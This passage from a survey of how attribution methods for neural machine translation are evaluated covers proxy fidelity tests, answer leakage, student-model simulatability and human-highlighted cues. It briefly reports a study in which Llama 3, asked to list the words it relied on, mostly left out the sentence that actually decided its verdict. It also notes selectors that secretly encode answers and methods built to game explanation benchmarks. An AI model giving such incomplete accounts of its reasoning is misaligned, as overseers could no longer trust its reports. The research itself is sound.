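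| | Selected when the model writes *believe* | Selected when the model writes *think* | Perplexity of the best proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | glaube | glaube | 2 |
| Method B | ich | auch | 1 |
| Method C | fest | eher | 1 |

Method A's proxy always receives the same words, so it can only guess between *believe* and *think*, and its perplexity is 2. Method C deserves its perfect score because it selects the words that determined the translation model's choice. Method B gets the same score by selecting *ich* or *auch*, which occur in every sentence and had no effect on that choice. Its proxy has learned to predict *believe* from *ich* and *think* from *auch*.

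Neural networks can learn to encode the answer in their choice of which input features to select. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined a method that trains two networks together, a selector that picks part of the input and a predictor that classifies the input from that part alone. On images of handwritten digits, the selector passed on a single pixel and the predictor was right 96% of the time. One pixel cannot show which digit someone wrote. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's location. Jethani and colleagues also proved that one selected feature is always enough for such a code if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many input features as possible answers.

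The attribution methods in the study by Li and colleagues were not trained in this way, so nothing pushed them to encode the answer in their choice of words. The fixed k also prevents a method from signalling the answer through the number of words it selects. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that does this by passing on the first word of a text if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. But an ordinary attribution method can reveal part of the answer without any code.

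The selection can, for instance, show the proxy which source word to translate next. In the German example, the source contains *ich* and the prefix contains *but* at steps 2, 3 and 4, where the model writes *I*, *also* and *believe*. Someone who knew only that these two words were present would have three candidates for the next word, but would choose *I* if told that the method had selected *ich* as the most important source word. Deciding which part of the source to translate next is a large part of the model's task, and the selection gives the proxy the result of that decision without showing which words led to it.

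A method can also hide the evidence against the answer. Suppose a sentence contains both *fest* and *eher*, and the model gives *believe* 52% and *think* 48%. Prediction difference may well select *fest*, because removing it lowers the probability of *believe*. Removing *eher* raises that probability, so the method gives *eher* a negative score and leaves it out. The proxy then sees only the word that favours *believe*, although the model saw both. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives a medical example. A patient whose notes suggest a 55% chance of returning to hospital may appear to have an 80% chance if the explanation leaves *denies* out of *denies chest pain*. Gradient norm ignores signs, so it could select *eher* instead. That would correctly identify a word that mattered, but it would mislead the proxy and raise the perplexity.

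Even a small leak could affect the ranking. Halving a perplexity takes one bit of information per word, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The gap between gradient norm (10.8) and prediction difference (5.5) is about that large. With 20 source words and 10 prefix words, there are 200 ways to select one of each, so the selection can carry up to 7.6 bits.

Li and colleagues report no test for leakage, so how much it affected their results is unknown. Leakage can't explain the whole ranking, because gradient times input also uses the answer and still came last. The comparison with attention is the least reliable, because attention is the only one of the four methods whose formula does not contain the answer.

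### One proxy for every method

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed EVAL-X as a remedy. It trains a single proxy on randomly selected parts of the input, then uses that proxy to judge every explanation method. The random selection doesn't depend on the answer, so the proxy can't learn a code that links the two. In the made-up corpus, this proxy would learn that *ich* precedes *believe* and *think* equally often. Method B's perplexity would rise to 2, while Method C's would stay at 1.

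Sharing one proxy across attribution methods would also take less computation for translation. Li and colleagues train a separate proxy for each method on the words it selects from a large corpus, so every method must be run on that corpus. A shared proxy needs attributions only for the test sentences.

A method designed to score well can game this evaluation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took the label a classifier predicted for a film review and selected the ten words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had reached it. EVAL-X recovered the right label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. With 100 words, the two were practically equal. Unlike *ich* and *auch*, typical words are real evidence for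 the label, so in one sense EVAL-X was right to reward them. But the classifier may not have used them, which is the same problem as in the *zwei Häuser* example.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the idea of a code precisely. An explanation is encoding if, for someone who already knows the selected values, learning that the method selected them still changes the probability of the answer. By this definition, selecting *ich* at step 2 is encoding even though *ich* is the correct source word.

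They illustrate the limits of EVAL-X with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the answer equals a with a probability of 90%. If c is 0, it equals b with a probability of 90%. An explanation that shows whichever of a and b counted, but never c, hides the reason why that coin counted. The best possible proxies would have these perplexities:

| Explanation shows | Proxy trained on these selections | Proxy trained on random selections |
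|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that counted | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Only the coin that counted | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Always a | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Always c | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A proxy like Li and colleagues' does not distinguish the second explanation from the complete one. The shared proxy does, but it still scores the second explanation higher than the two that fully show how they made their selection. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is proportional to how much the selection itself reveals about the answer once the selected values are known. They prove that a large enough penalty ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one.

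They also used the penalized score on explanations written by the language model Llama 3. The model judged film reviews such as *My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow*, which ended with either *That is it* or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They prompted it to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were reversed. They have not applied the score to translation, where the penalty would be harder to estimate because each translated word has its own set of selected words and thousands of possible answers.

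*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that the usual objective for training a selector and a predictor together is flawed. The features that minimize the training loss are not the ones that minimize the quantity the loss stands in for, so better training alone would not fix the problem.

For translation, the model that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned with random words left out comes closest to a shared proxy. It can handle incomplete contexts, is not tailored to any particular attribution method, and is a version of the translation model, not a separate network. They also explain why joint training of the selector and predictor does not carry over from classification to translation. A translation model shares its internal vectors across all the words it predicts, so words selected for one prediction would also be indirectly available to the others. Preventing this would take computing time that grows with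 the cube of the sentence length.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who cite the fidelity score as closely related earlier work, also judge an explanation by how much it helps a second model. Their second model translates whole sentences and receives the full source sentence and the complete attribution map instead of a few selected words.

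## Giving attribution maps to a student model

The student model in the 2026 experiments of Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaces the person in an older kind of test, which measures simulatability, or how well an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed such tests in 2017, and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran them in 2020. Participants try to predict a classifier's output, first without explanations and then with them, and the better explanation is the one that improves their accuracy more.

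Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, illustrate the idea with university admissions. An applicant trying to predict a committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gave its reasons, the applicant should predict new decisions better. Saying that it received too many applications would not help, because that reason applies to every rejection.

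People can study only a few examples, which makes the test hard to run. Hase and Bansal's participants learned from 16 or 32 examples, and many of the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant. Pruthi and colleagues also tested 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 film reviews with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions for 20 more reviews without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the reviews, so workers could not succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. Their average accuracy was 68% after studying explanations from LIME, 69% after attention weights and 75% after randomly chosen words. None of these differences was statistically significant. The main reason for using a neural network as the student is that it can learn from thousands of examples.

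### Putting the map into the student's attention

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used eight attribution methods to compute maps from two trained translation models, which served as teachers. Marian-MT has about 74 million parameters and a separate version for each language pair, while the multilingual mBART has 610 million. In the main experiment, each map explained a human translation rather than one generated by the teacher.

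The students had the same design as Marian-MT but started untrained. Each learned to translate German, French or Arabic into English from 220,000 sentence pairs and received the attribution map for every pair. At test time, it received a new source sentence and the map for that sentence's human translation, and had to translate the sentence. A baseline student learned from the same sentences without maps. A method's score is the difference in BLEU between the student given that method's maps and the baseline.

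The map enters the computation just before softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into attention weights. Let A be the table of matches and E the map, with each of its columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The student replaces A with A + E, the entry-by-entry product A × E, the average (A + E)/2, or E alone. In the earlier example, matches of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the map has 0, 1 and 0.2 at these positions, the weights change as follows.

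| Operation | New matches | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Add | 2, 2, 0.2 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08 |
| Multiply | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Average | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 |
| Replace | 0, 1, 0.2 | 0.20, 0.55, 0.25 |

A position with a match of 0 still gets a positive weight from softmax. The operations also differ in how much the map can affect the weights. Adding the map can raise one position's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Replacement limits the ratio between any two weights to the same figure, and averaging limits the map's effect to a factor of about 1.65. Multiplication has no such limit, because the student can learn to produce larger matches. If it learns matches of 10, the product is 10 where the map has a 1 and 0 where the map has a 0, so nearly all the weight goes to positions where the map has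 a 1.

In the main experiments, the map went into the encoder's self-attention, where source words attend to each other. This is an odd place for it because the map has a column for each target word, while the self-attention table has a column for each source word. In their 2025 study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues laid the map over the self-attention table and filled the missing entries with zeros, so the column for the third target word landed on the third source word, even if their meanings were unrelated. The 2026 students presumably received their maps in the same way.

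### Which maps helped

The table shows the BLEU scores of students that multiplied their matches by the map.

| | Marian-MT, German | Marian-MT, French | Marian-MT, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
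| Layer gradient times activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Attention and value zeroing were the top two methods for both teachers and all three language pairs, and GradientSHAP always came last. The gradient norm and gradient times input were never more than a point apart, although their fidelity scores were very different in Li and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that taking the L2 norm removes the signs from gradient times input.

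Multiplication was the best operation throughout and averaging was almost always the worst, as expected given the limits on the map's influence. For example, with value zeroing maps from Marian-MT, German-English BLEU was 45.8 after multiplication, 41.9 after replacement, 41.8 after addition and 40.2 after averaging. Applying the map to only four of the eight attention heads made little difference.

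For attention, though, the choice of operation decided whether the method looked good. Attention maps from mBART raised German-English BLEU from 26.1 to 39.0 with multiplication, but lowered it slightly with each of the other three operations. With addition, attention fell from second place to sixth. In these maps, the last source token gets the highest score for nearly every target word, much like the closing tokens that Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied. The informative differences between the other source words are therefore small, and only multiplication lets the student magnify them.

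Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested two kinds of meaningless map. Random numbers lowered German-English BLEU to 23.0, and a nearly diagonal map, which links words by position, lowered it to 21.6. The results for French and Arabic were similar. The large gains therefore depend on what the maps contain, not just on having an extra table in the network. But random numbers are a weak baseline, and outperforming them does not show that the content is related to how the teacher reached its output.

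### The same maps in cross-attention

Putting Marian-MT's maps in the student's cross-attention rarely raised BLEU and often lowered it, even though cross-attention is the most natural place for a map from source words to target words. The largest improvement was 4.7 BLEU, with integrated gradients for French-English. Attention maps, which had been among the best in the encoder, were the worst for German-English under three of the four operations. Replacing the student's own matches with attention maps lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7 for German-English and from 40.7 to 13.7 for Arabic-English.

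Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map stops matching the student's translation. The map's fifth column explains the fifth word of the human translation. If the student has added a word or chosen a different order, that column no longer fits the word the student is about to produce, and it keeps the student from correcting itself. This is plausible, and it would explain why attention maps, which follow the human translation closely, were so harmful.

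It also makes the encoder results harder to interpret. Both experiments use the same maps, so the maps explain the teacher equally well in each, but the ranking of the methods depends on where the student receives the maps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder works better because it makes information about the future translation available to the whole sentence. If so, at least part of the gain comes from giving the student information about the answer in advance.

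### Imitating the teacher

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a second experiment to test faithfulness. They had Marian-MT translate the source sentences, computed maps for those translations, and trained students to reproduce the translations.

Even without maps, reproducing the teacher's translations was easier than reproducing human ones. For German-English, the baseline student scored 54.6 BLEU against the teacher's translations and 25.8 against the human ones. The best maps raised the score against the teacher's translations to 75.4 for German, 83.0 for French and 82.8 for Arabic. Attention and value zeroing again gave the highest scores, and GradientSHAP again gave the lowest.

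Some results between these extremes look unstable. For French-English with multiplication, students scored 73.4 with maps from the gradient norm and 62.2 with maps from gradient times input, although the two methods differed by only 0.3 points with human translations. With addition, the gradient norm scored 53.6, practically the same as the baseline. Each figure is a single score with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs, so the order of the middle methods deserves little weight.

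Explaining the teacher's own output is better than explaining human translations, but at test time the student still receives a map of the translation it has to reproduce.

### What the student can read off the map

A translation of *ich glaube aber auch* could open with *but* or with *I*. The first column of a sensible map will peak at *aber* if the human translator wrote *But I also believe*, and at *ich* if the translator wrote *I also believe, however*. The map therefore gives a student model information about which order to use before the student has generated any tokens. It also provides the length of the translation, since it has one column for each target token.

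Giving attribution maps to a student model leaks much more information than the proxy test, where the selection concerned one word at a time. Naming the most important of 20 source words for each of 23 target words can convey up to 99 bits, though much of that would be predictable from the source sentence alone.

In one published example, the German sentence *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre* has a nine-word human translation, *I thought that would be the end of it*. The baseline student produced *I thought it was finished*, which conveys the meaning well in five words but scores only 9.9 BLEU. With maps from Marian-MT, seven of the eight students produced nine words and the other produced eight. The student with value zeroing maps output *I thought this might be the end of it* and scored 58.1. This is weak evidence because it is only one sentence, but here the map brought the student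 closer to the translator's wording without making the translation clearly better.

Length alone probably does not account for the gains. The random maps did not help, although they also revealed the length if they had the same dimensions as the real ones. The student more likely benefits from information about which source word each target word corresponds to, and a map could contain that without describing the teacher's computation.

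### A table that explains no model

The clearest evidence of this comes from the group's earlier work. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained student models with maps from three attribution methods, using 200,000 sentence pairs in each of four language pairs. In each map, they set the score of the highest-scoring target word for each source word to one and all other scores to zero, then multiplied the result into the encoder's self-attention.

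To find out what linguistic information the maps held, they also trained students with tables made without a translation model. For the first table, the program spaCy labelled every source and target word with its part of speech, and the table had a 1 wherever the two labels matched. A noun in the translation was therefore linked to every noun in the source, including those it did not translate. A second table matched words by grammatical role, and a third by type of name, such as a person or a place.

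| BLEU | French-English | Spanish-Italian | German-English | English-Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient norm | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Part of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| Grammatical role | 37.7 | 38.2 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| Type of name | 27.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 11.6 |

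For French-English and Spanish-Italian, the part-of-speech table helped more than any attribution map. The table can't be a faithful explanation of the teacher, because it doesn't depend on the teacher. A gain in BLEU is therefore not enough to show that a map is faithful.

The table helps because it contains information about the target. If the seventh column marks the source nouns, the student can infer that the seventh word of the translation is a noun. In *But I also believe*, each of the four words could have a different label, so matching the labels might even produce the correct word alignment.

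The attribution maps beat the part-of-speech table for the other two language pairs, by 2.6 points for German-English and 16.8 for English-Danish, so they contain information that the table lacks. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that long compound words partly explain the German result, since every piece of a split word gets the label of the whole word. The comparison also disadvantaged the attribution maps, because each source word could keep only one link, while the part-of-speech table could have many. In the 2026 study, which kept the full range of scores, attention maps from Marian-MT raised French-English BLEU by 28.8 points, compared with 11.2 in 2025. Full maps might therefore beat the part-of-speech table for every language pair, but the 2026 study did not repeat that comparison.

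Even if they did, the objection would stand. Fast-align's links don't depend on the teacher either, and they identify the matching source word much more precisely than a part-of-speech label does. A student given those links would be a more demanding control than one given random numbers. If it did as well as the students with attention maps, there would be no reason to think the test measures anything about the teacher.

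### The authors' defence

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the map depends on the answer. They call this an oracle setting and chose it to compare methods under controlled conditions. They write that the BLEU scores are relative indicators of explanation quality and do not measure how well the students would translate in normal use. They left out measures of meaning because they see the maps as a kind of memory from which the student can "reconstruct the future target sequence", so overlap with the target's wording is what matters.

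Attribution maps reveal information about the target, so a student's score of 74 is not a breakthrough in translation. The maps also differ in how much they reveal and in how easily a student can use it, so the ranking of methods may reflect these differences rather than faithfulness. A method that linked every target word to its source word would score very well, even if the teacher had relied on something else.

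One can reasonably argue that the test measures useful alignment information, because a good attribution map should show which source words matter for which target words, and a student can benefit only if the map gets this right. Unlike alignment error rate (AER), the test needs no human-annotated word alignments and uses the whole map instead of only the highest scores. But like AER, it assumes that the model produces each target word because of the corresponding source word.

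The stated limitations mostly concern coverage. Producing the maps and training the students took a lot of computation, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested mostly gradient-based methods and left out computationally intensive perturbation methods such as LIME. They also did not test prediction difference, the method with the best fidelity score. The maps have no rows for the target prefix, and the researchers say the choice of layer needs more systematic study.

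### Maps that another network can rebuild

Nourbakhsh and colleagues explain the ranking differently. They suggest that students benefit most from maps that a Transformer could have produced itself. To test this, they trained a small network, the Attributor, to reproduce the teacher's attribution map from a source sentence and its translation, without access to the teacher's internal computation. For each target token, they then measured how many of the three highest-scoring source tokens in the teacher's map were also in the Attributor's top three.

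Across the eight methods, this overlap had a strong linear correlation with the students' BLEU scores, between about 0.88 and 0.97 depending on the language pair and operation. A measure that compared all the scores in a column, not just the top three, correlated only weakly with BLEU. Value zeroing, for example, scored poorly on that measure although its maps were among the most useful. The student therefore seems to rely mainly on a few source words for each target word.

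Each correlation involves only eight methods, so the two that did best may account for much of it. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were typically between 0.65 and 0.85. That is still fairly strong, but it is little evidence about faithfulness. The Attributor learns whatever it can predict about the map from the two sentences, so it could presumably learn fast-align's links very well. If a teacher sometimes relied on an unexpected word, a faithful map would show that and be harder for the Attributor to reconstruct.

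Maps can also be regular for trivial reasons. mBART's attention maps were the easiest of its maps to reproduce, because the last source token nearly always had the highest score. The most useful maps also tended to concentrate their scores on fewer source words, but mBART's attention maps did so because of this uninformative pattern.

### Withholding the explanation at test time

Pruthi and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving the student explanations only during training. At test time, the student must predict the teacher's output on new inputs without explanations. The score is simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree. An explanation can raise this score only if the student learns something from it that applies to other examples.

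Their main experiment used a teacher that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation consisted of the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest. In one version, an extra term in the training objective pushed the student's attention towards those words. In the other, the student learned to predict both the classification and which words were in the explanation.

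They also included a trivial explanation that marked the first 10% of the words if the verdict was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. A student that saw these explanations at test time could work out every verdict from them. The table gives the accuracy of students trained on 1,000 reviews with the first version, using BERT-base, a pretrained language model.

| Explanation during training | Simulation accuracy |
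|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Trivial | 82.8% |
| Random words | 90.6% |
| LIME | 91.3% |
| Gradient norm | 91.6% |
| Gradient times input | 91.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% |
| Attention | 93.9% |

The trivial explanation did worse than no explanation, so the design blocks the most obvious way to cheat. Attention came first, as it often did in the translation experiments. It also did well with students that had no attention mechanism and learned by predicting the marked words, which suggests that it did not win only because students learned through their own attention. This makes it less likely that the success of attention maps in translation is entirely due to leakage, although classifying reviews is a much simpler task.

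The ranking depended somewhat on the student. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement averaged 0.52 across different combinations of student and training method, and was 0.95 when only settings such as the learning rate and network size changed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the operation and the place where the map entered the network, but all their students used the Marian-MT architecture.

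Withholding explanations also makes the effect smaller, and more training data can remove it. In a question-answering experiment, explanations improved the student's score by 7.9 points after 250 examples and by 2.9 after 4,000, but gave no benefit after 16,000. With enough examples, a student can work out the teacher's behaviour without explanations, so comparisons between methods have to use fairly small training sets.

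The design also does not fully separate faithfulness from plausibility. If the teacher usually classifies reviews correctly, highlighting *dreadfully boring* will help a student predict its labels, whether or not the teacher relied on those words. Pruthi and colleagues found that passages highlighted by people raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% after 600 reviews. That student was learning labels given by people, but the same highlights would probably also help it imitate an accurate classifier. The test would be most informative on inputs the teacher gets wrong, because an explanation that points to the right evidence for the task, but not to what the teacher relied on, should mislead the student there.

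A similar test for translation would train the student with attribution maps and then have it translate without them. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggested training models this way so that nobody would have to compute maps for new sentences. Testing without maps would also remove the direct leak from the comparison, but the student models in their 2026 work still received a map with every test sentence.

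## Words that people say decided the translation

Pruthi and colleagues found that a student model learned more from film reviews in which people had highlighted the relevant passages. Researchers can also use such highlights to test an attribution map directly. They ask people which words they need to settle a translation choice, then check whether the map gives those words high scores. The highlights can include anything that bears on the choice, such as a noun two sentences earlier or a word already in the translation, whereas a word alignment only links an output word to the word it translates.

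The test works best for choices with a clear cue. Most people would struggle to say which words make *believe* a better choice than *think* in the German example, but they can usually say why a French pronoun is masculine.

### A pronoun worked through

*Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a collection of subtitles, in which *Have we got her report?* is followed by *Yes, it's in the infirmary already.* In French, *it* has to become *il* or *elle*, depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. The French word for the report, *rapport*, is masculine, so *il* is correct, but a model that Yin and colleagues had trained translated *it* as *elle*.

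An earlier line, *Look after her a lot*, mentions a woman, and its French translation contains the feminine pronoun *la*. Suppose that a translator marks *report* and *rapport* as the deciding words, and that an attribution method gives these made-up scores for *elle*:

| Word | Marked by the translator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| her (in *Look after her*) | no | 0.30 |
| la | no | 0.25 |
| rapport | yes | 0.20 |
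| report | yes | 0.10 |
| All other words together | no | 0.15 |

Researchers can compare the marks with the scores in several ways. One is to measure the marked words' share of the total score, which is 0.30 here. Another is to find the rank of the highest-scoring marked word, which is third. Researchers can also compute F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which needs a cut-off for how many words count as selected. If the three highest-scoring words are selected, one of the three is marked (a precision of 1/3), and one of the two marked words is selected (a recall of 1/2), so F1 is 0.40. If only the top two are selected, F1 is 0.

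The explanation may be accurate even though it looks poor on every measure, because a model that connected *it* with the woman would also write *elle*. The comparison alone can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that used the wrong cue.

### What translators mark and where a model attends

Yin and colleagues hired 20 freelance English-French translators and gave each of them 400 examples. Each example had an English sentence and two French translations that differed in one ambiguous word. Some examples also included the previous sentence in one or both languages, or the previous five in both. The translators chose the correct translation and highlighted the words that had helped them. If several words would each have been enough, they were to mark only the most salient. The resulting data set, SCAT, contains 14,000 examples of *it* and *they*. The translators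 also annotated words with several meanings, such as *charm*, which can be *charme* (personal appeal) or *porte-bonheur* (a lucky charm).

For the pronouns, the translators agreed on 91.0% of the answers but much less on the highlights. The average F1 between two translators' highlights was 0.52 for pronouns and 0.46 for words with several meanings. Yin and colleagues call this high agreement, but they discarded submissions with irrelevant highlights that their own bilingual annotators had not chosen, which may have raised it. At this level of agreement, a map with an F1 of about 0.5 could match one translator as well as another translator does.

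The translators chose the right pronoun 78.4% of the time without context and 95.9% of the time with five previous sentences in each language. They most often marked the antecedent, the noun that the pronoun stands for. They marked it 3,853 times in the French text and 1,297 times in the English, which makes sense because only the French noun has grammatical gender.

Yin and colleagues then compared the highlights with the attention of a Transformer that read the five previous sentences in both languages. They measured its attention from the ambiguous pronoun in 1,000 examples and reported the best result among all layers and heads.

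| | Equal weights | Encoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on marked words | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Rank of the first marked token | 12.6 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 13.5 |

The encoder's 0.61 is less impressive than it looks because it is the best result from 48 heads. The translators had mostly relied on the French text, which the model reads through decoder self-attention. Even the best decoder self-attention head ranked the first marked token lower than equal weights would.

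A masking test by Yin and colleagues indicates that this mismatch came partly from the model itself. The model gave the correct translation a higher probability than the wrong one 82.5% of the time with the full context and 65.3% of the time with all of the context masked. Masking only the marked words lowered this rate to 75.1%, only slightly below the 76.0% that resulted from masking a random 10% of the context words. The random masking probably removed more words, so a marked word may still have mattered more than an average one. But the model clearly depended on the marked words less than the translators did, and looking only at the best encoder head would not have revealed this.

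The task may also have influenced which words people marked. Yin and colleagues point out that choosing between two finished translations is different from translating, and that people might look at the source more when they translate.

### Finding the choices that depend on context

In SCAT, the researchers chose the pronoun in advance as the word to explain. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) objects that this limits the test to phenomena people already have in mind. The paper's method, PECoRe, first finds the output words that depend on earlier sentences and then looks for the cause.

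The model translates a sentence with its context. PECoRe then feeds the same translation to the model without the context and compares the probabilities at each step. The best measure of the change was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes the whole vocabulary into account:

D = Σ P_with(v) · log(P_with(v) / P_without(v))

Here v runs over every word the model could produce next. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes *Sont-elles à l'hôtel?* ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine *they*). Suppose that, after *Sont-*, the model gives *elles* 80% and *ils* 20% with the context, but 10% and 90% without it. The divergence is then about 1.36. If adding the context only raises *à* from 94% to 95%, its divergence is close to 0. PECoRe flags tokens whose divergence is more than one standard deviation above the average for that example.

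In the second step, a contrastive attribution method scores each context word by how much it contributed to the model writing *elles* instead of *ils*, the word it would have written without the context. The context words whose scores stand out count as the cues.

Sarti and colleagues tested both steps on English-French translation. They checked the marks on SCAT examples, discarded faulty examples, and selected 250 with a cue in an earlier sentence. In some of the discarded examples, the automatic extraction had mistaken part of another word, such as the *it* in *hit*, for a pronoun. They added 400 handcrafted examples from the DiscEval-MT data set, in which two annotators who knew both languages well had marked the cues. The annotators' marks overlapped by 97% for pronouns and 90% for word choice. This agreement is much higher than on SCAT, although the measures may not be the same. Sarti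 and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of the sentences.

Sarti and colleagues used two sizes of the translation model OpusMT, and mBART-50, all trained further to use up to four previous sentences as context. The larger OpusMT model translated the pronoun correctly in 83% of the SCAT examples, but it needed the context to do so in only 58%. In the other 25%, it was also right without the context, which they attribute to defaults such as choosing the masculine. An explanation that pointed to the antecedent in one of these cases would match the human marks perfectly, even though the model would have produced the same pronoun without the context. On the handcrafted word-choice examples, the model was right in 38% of cases and needed the context in 10%.

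Contrastive gradients were the most robust way to find the cues, though every method varied a lot from one example to the next. When the methods were applied to the words flagged in the first step instead of those people had marked, the performance of the best single attention head dropped more than that of any other method. Sarti and colleagues had chosen that head because it best matched the human marks, so its earlier result was already a best case.

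PECoRe was also run on Wikipedia text without human annotations. In one passage, a mob of market women forces the French king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence begins *In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris*. French uses *ils* for a mixed group, and the model wrote *ils* when it translated the sentence alone, but it switched to the feminine *elles* when given the previous sentence as context. PECoRe traced this to the market women. In another passage, the model translated the rugby score *26-00* as *26:00*, which PECoRe traced to a kick-off time of *10:00* in the previous sentence.

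The switch from *ils* to *elles* is direct evidence that the earlier sentence caused the error. We can conclude that the mention of the market women caused it only if the attribution method is right. Replacing the women with men would test this.

### Gender cues without a right answer

Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, studied 60 English sentences that mention a person, such as *a consumer*, without clearly indicating the person's gender. For each sentence, 20 annotators had marked any words that affected their impression of the person's gender. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

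German usually requires a masculine or feminine noun for a person. The researchers translated the sentences with an OPUS-MT model and wrote a second version of each translation with the opposite gender by hand. They computed contrastive saliency at the first token where the two versions differ, for example where one has *der* and the other has *die*. They kept only the source words, scaled their scores to add up to 1, and removed the noun for the person, the end-of-sentence token, punctuation and words such as *the*.

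There is no general rule for how high a score must be before a word counts as salient, so the researchers tried four rules. For each one, the table shows the setting that gave the highest overlap with words marked by at least one annotator.

| Rule | Best setting | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring percentage of words | Top 5% | 81.67% |
| Take only the highest-scoring word | No setting | 81.67% |
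| Take every word above a fixed score | 0.06 | 78.72% |
| Take the top words until they reach a share of the sentence's total score | 20% | 83.33% |

In the sentence about the consumer, the highest-scoring words were *scotch* (0.079), *maker* (0.075) and *engage* (0.052). Together they reached 20% of the total, so the last rule selected all three. Hackenbuchner and colleagues used this rule for the rest of their analysis because it gave the highest overlap. But they chose it on the same 60 sentences, and it beat the top-word rule by about one sentence.

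In the 83% overlap, a word counted as a match if any one of 20 people had marked it. When the researchers required two people to agree, the best overlap fell to 68.33%. They report no comparison with randomly chosen words. When they extended the selection to words with half of the total score, the overlap was still 75.33%, which suggests that the annotators together had marked a large share of the eligible words. If so, random words would also have matched often.

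Humans and the model also differed in the kinds of words that influenced them. Nouns made up 31% of the model's salient words and verbs 28.7%, while people most often marked proper nouns, then adjectives, nouns and verbs. The model's salient words were usually only one or two grammatical links away from the noun for the person, but people also marked many words further away. This may be partly because people could mark whole phrases, such as *making fun of me*, which the researchers then split into words. The salient words that nobody had marked included numbers, a surname and words with a garbled apostrophe.

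A word that influences both the annotators and the model may not affect them in the same way. The model's translation was masculine in 88.3% of the 60 sentences, while most annotators imagined a woman in 33.3%. In at least 13 sentences, therefore, the translation was masculine even though most annotators imagined a woman. Saliency scores usually have no sign, so a word with a high score may have made the masculine less likely.

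Removing the noun for the person could also hide the main cause. If the model strongly tends to translate *consumer* as masculine, the context may have little effect on the choice, but some context word will still have the highest score.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues do not claim that their explanations are faithful, and the published version of their study, *What Triggers My Model?* (2026), describes it as exploratory. *Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a benchmark of natural gender-ambiguous sentences.

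### What a mismatch shows

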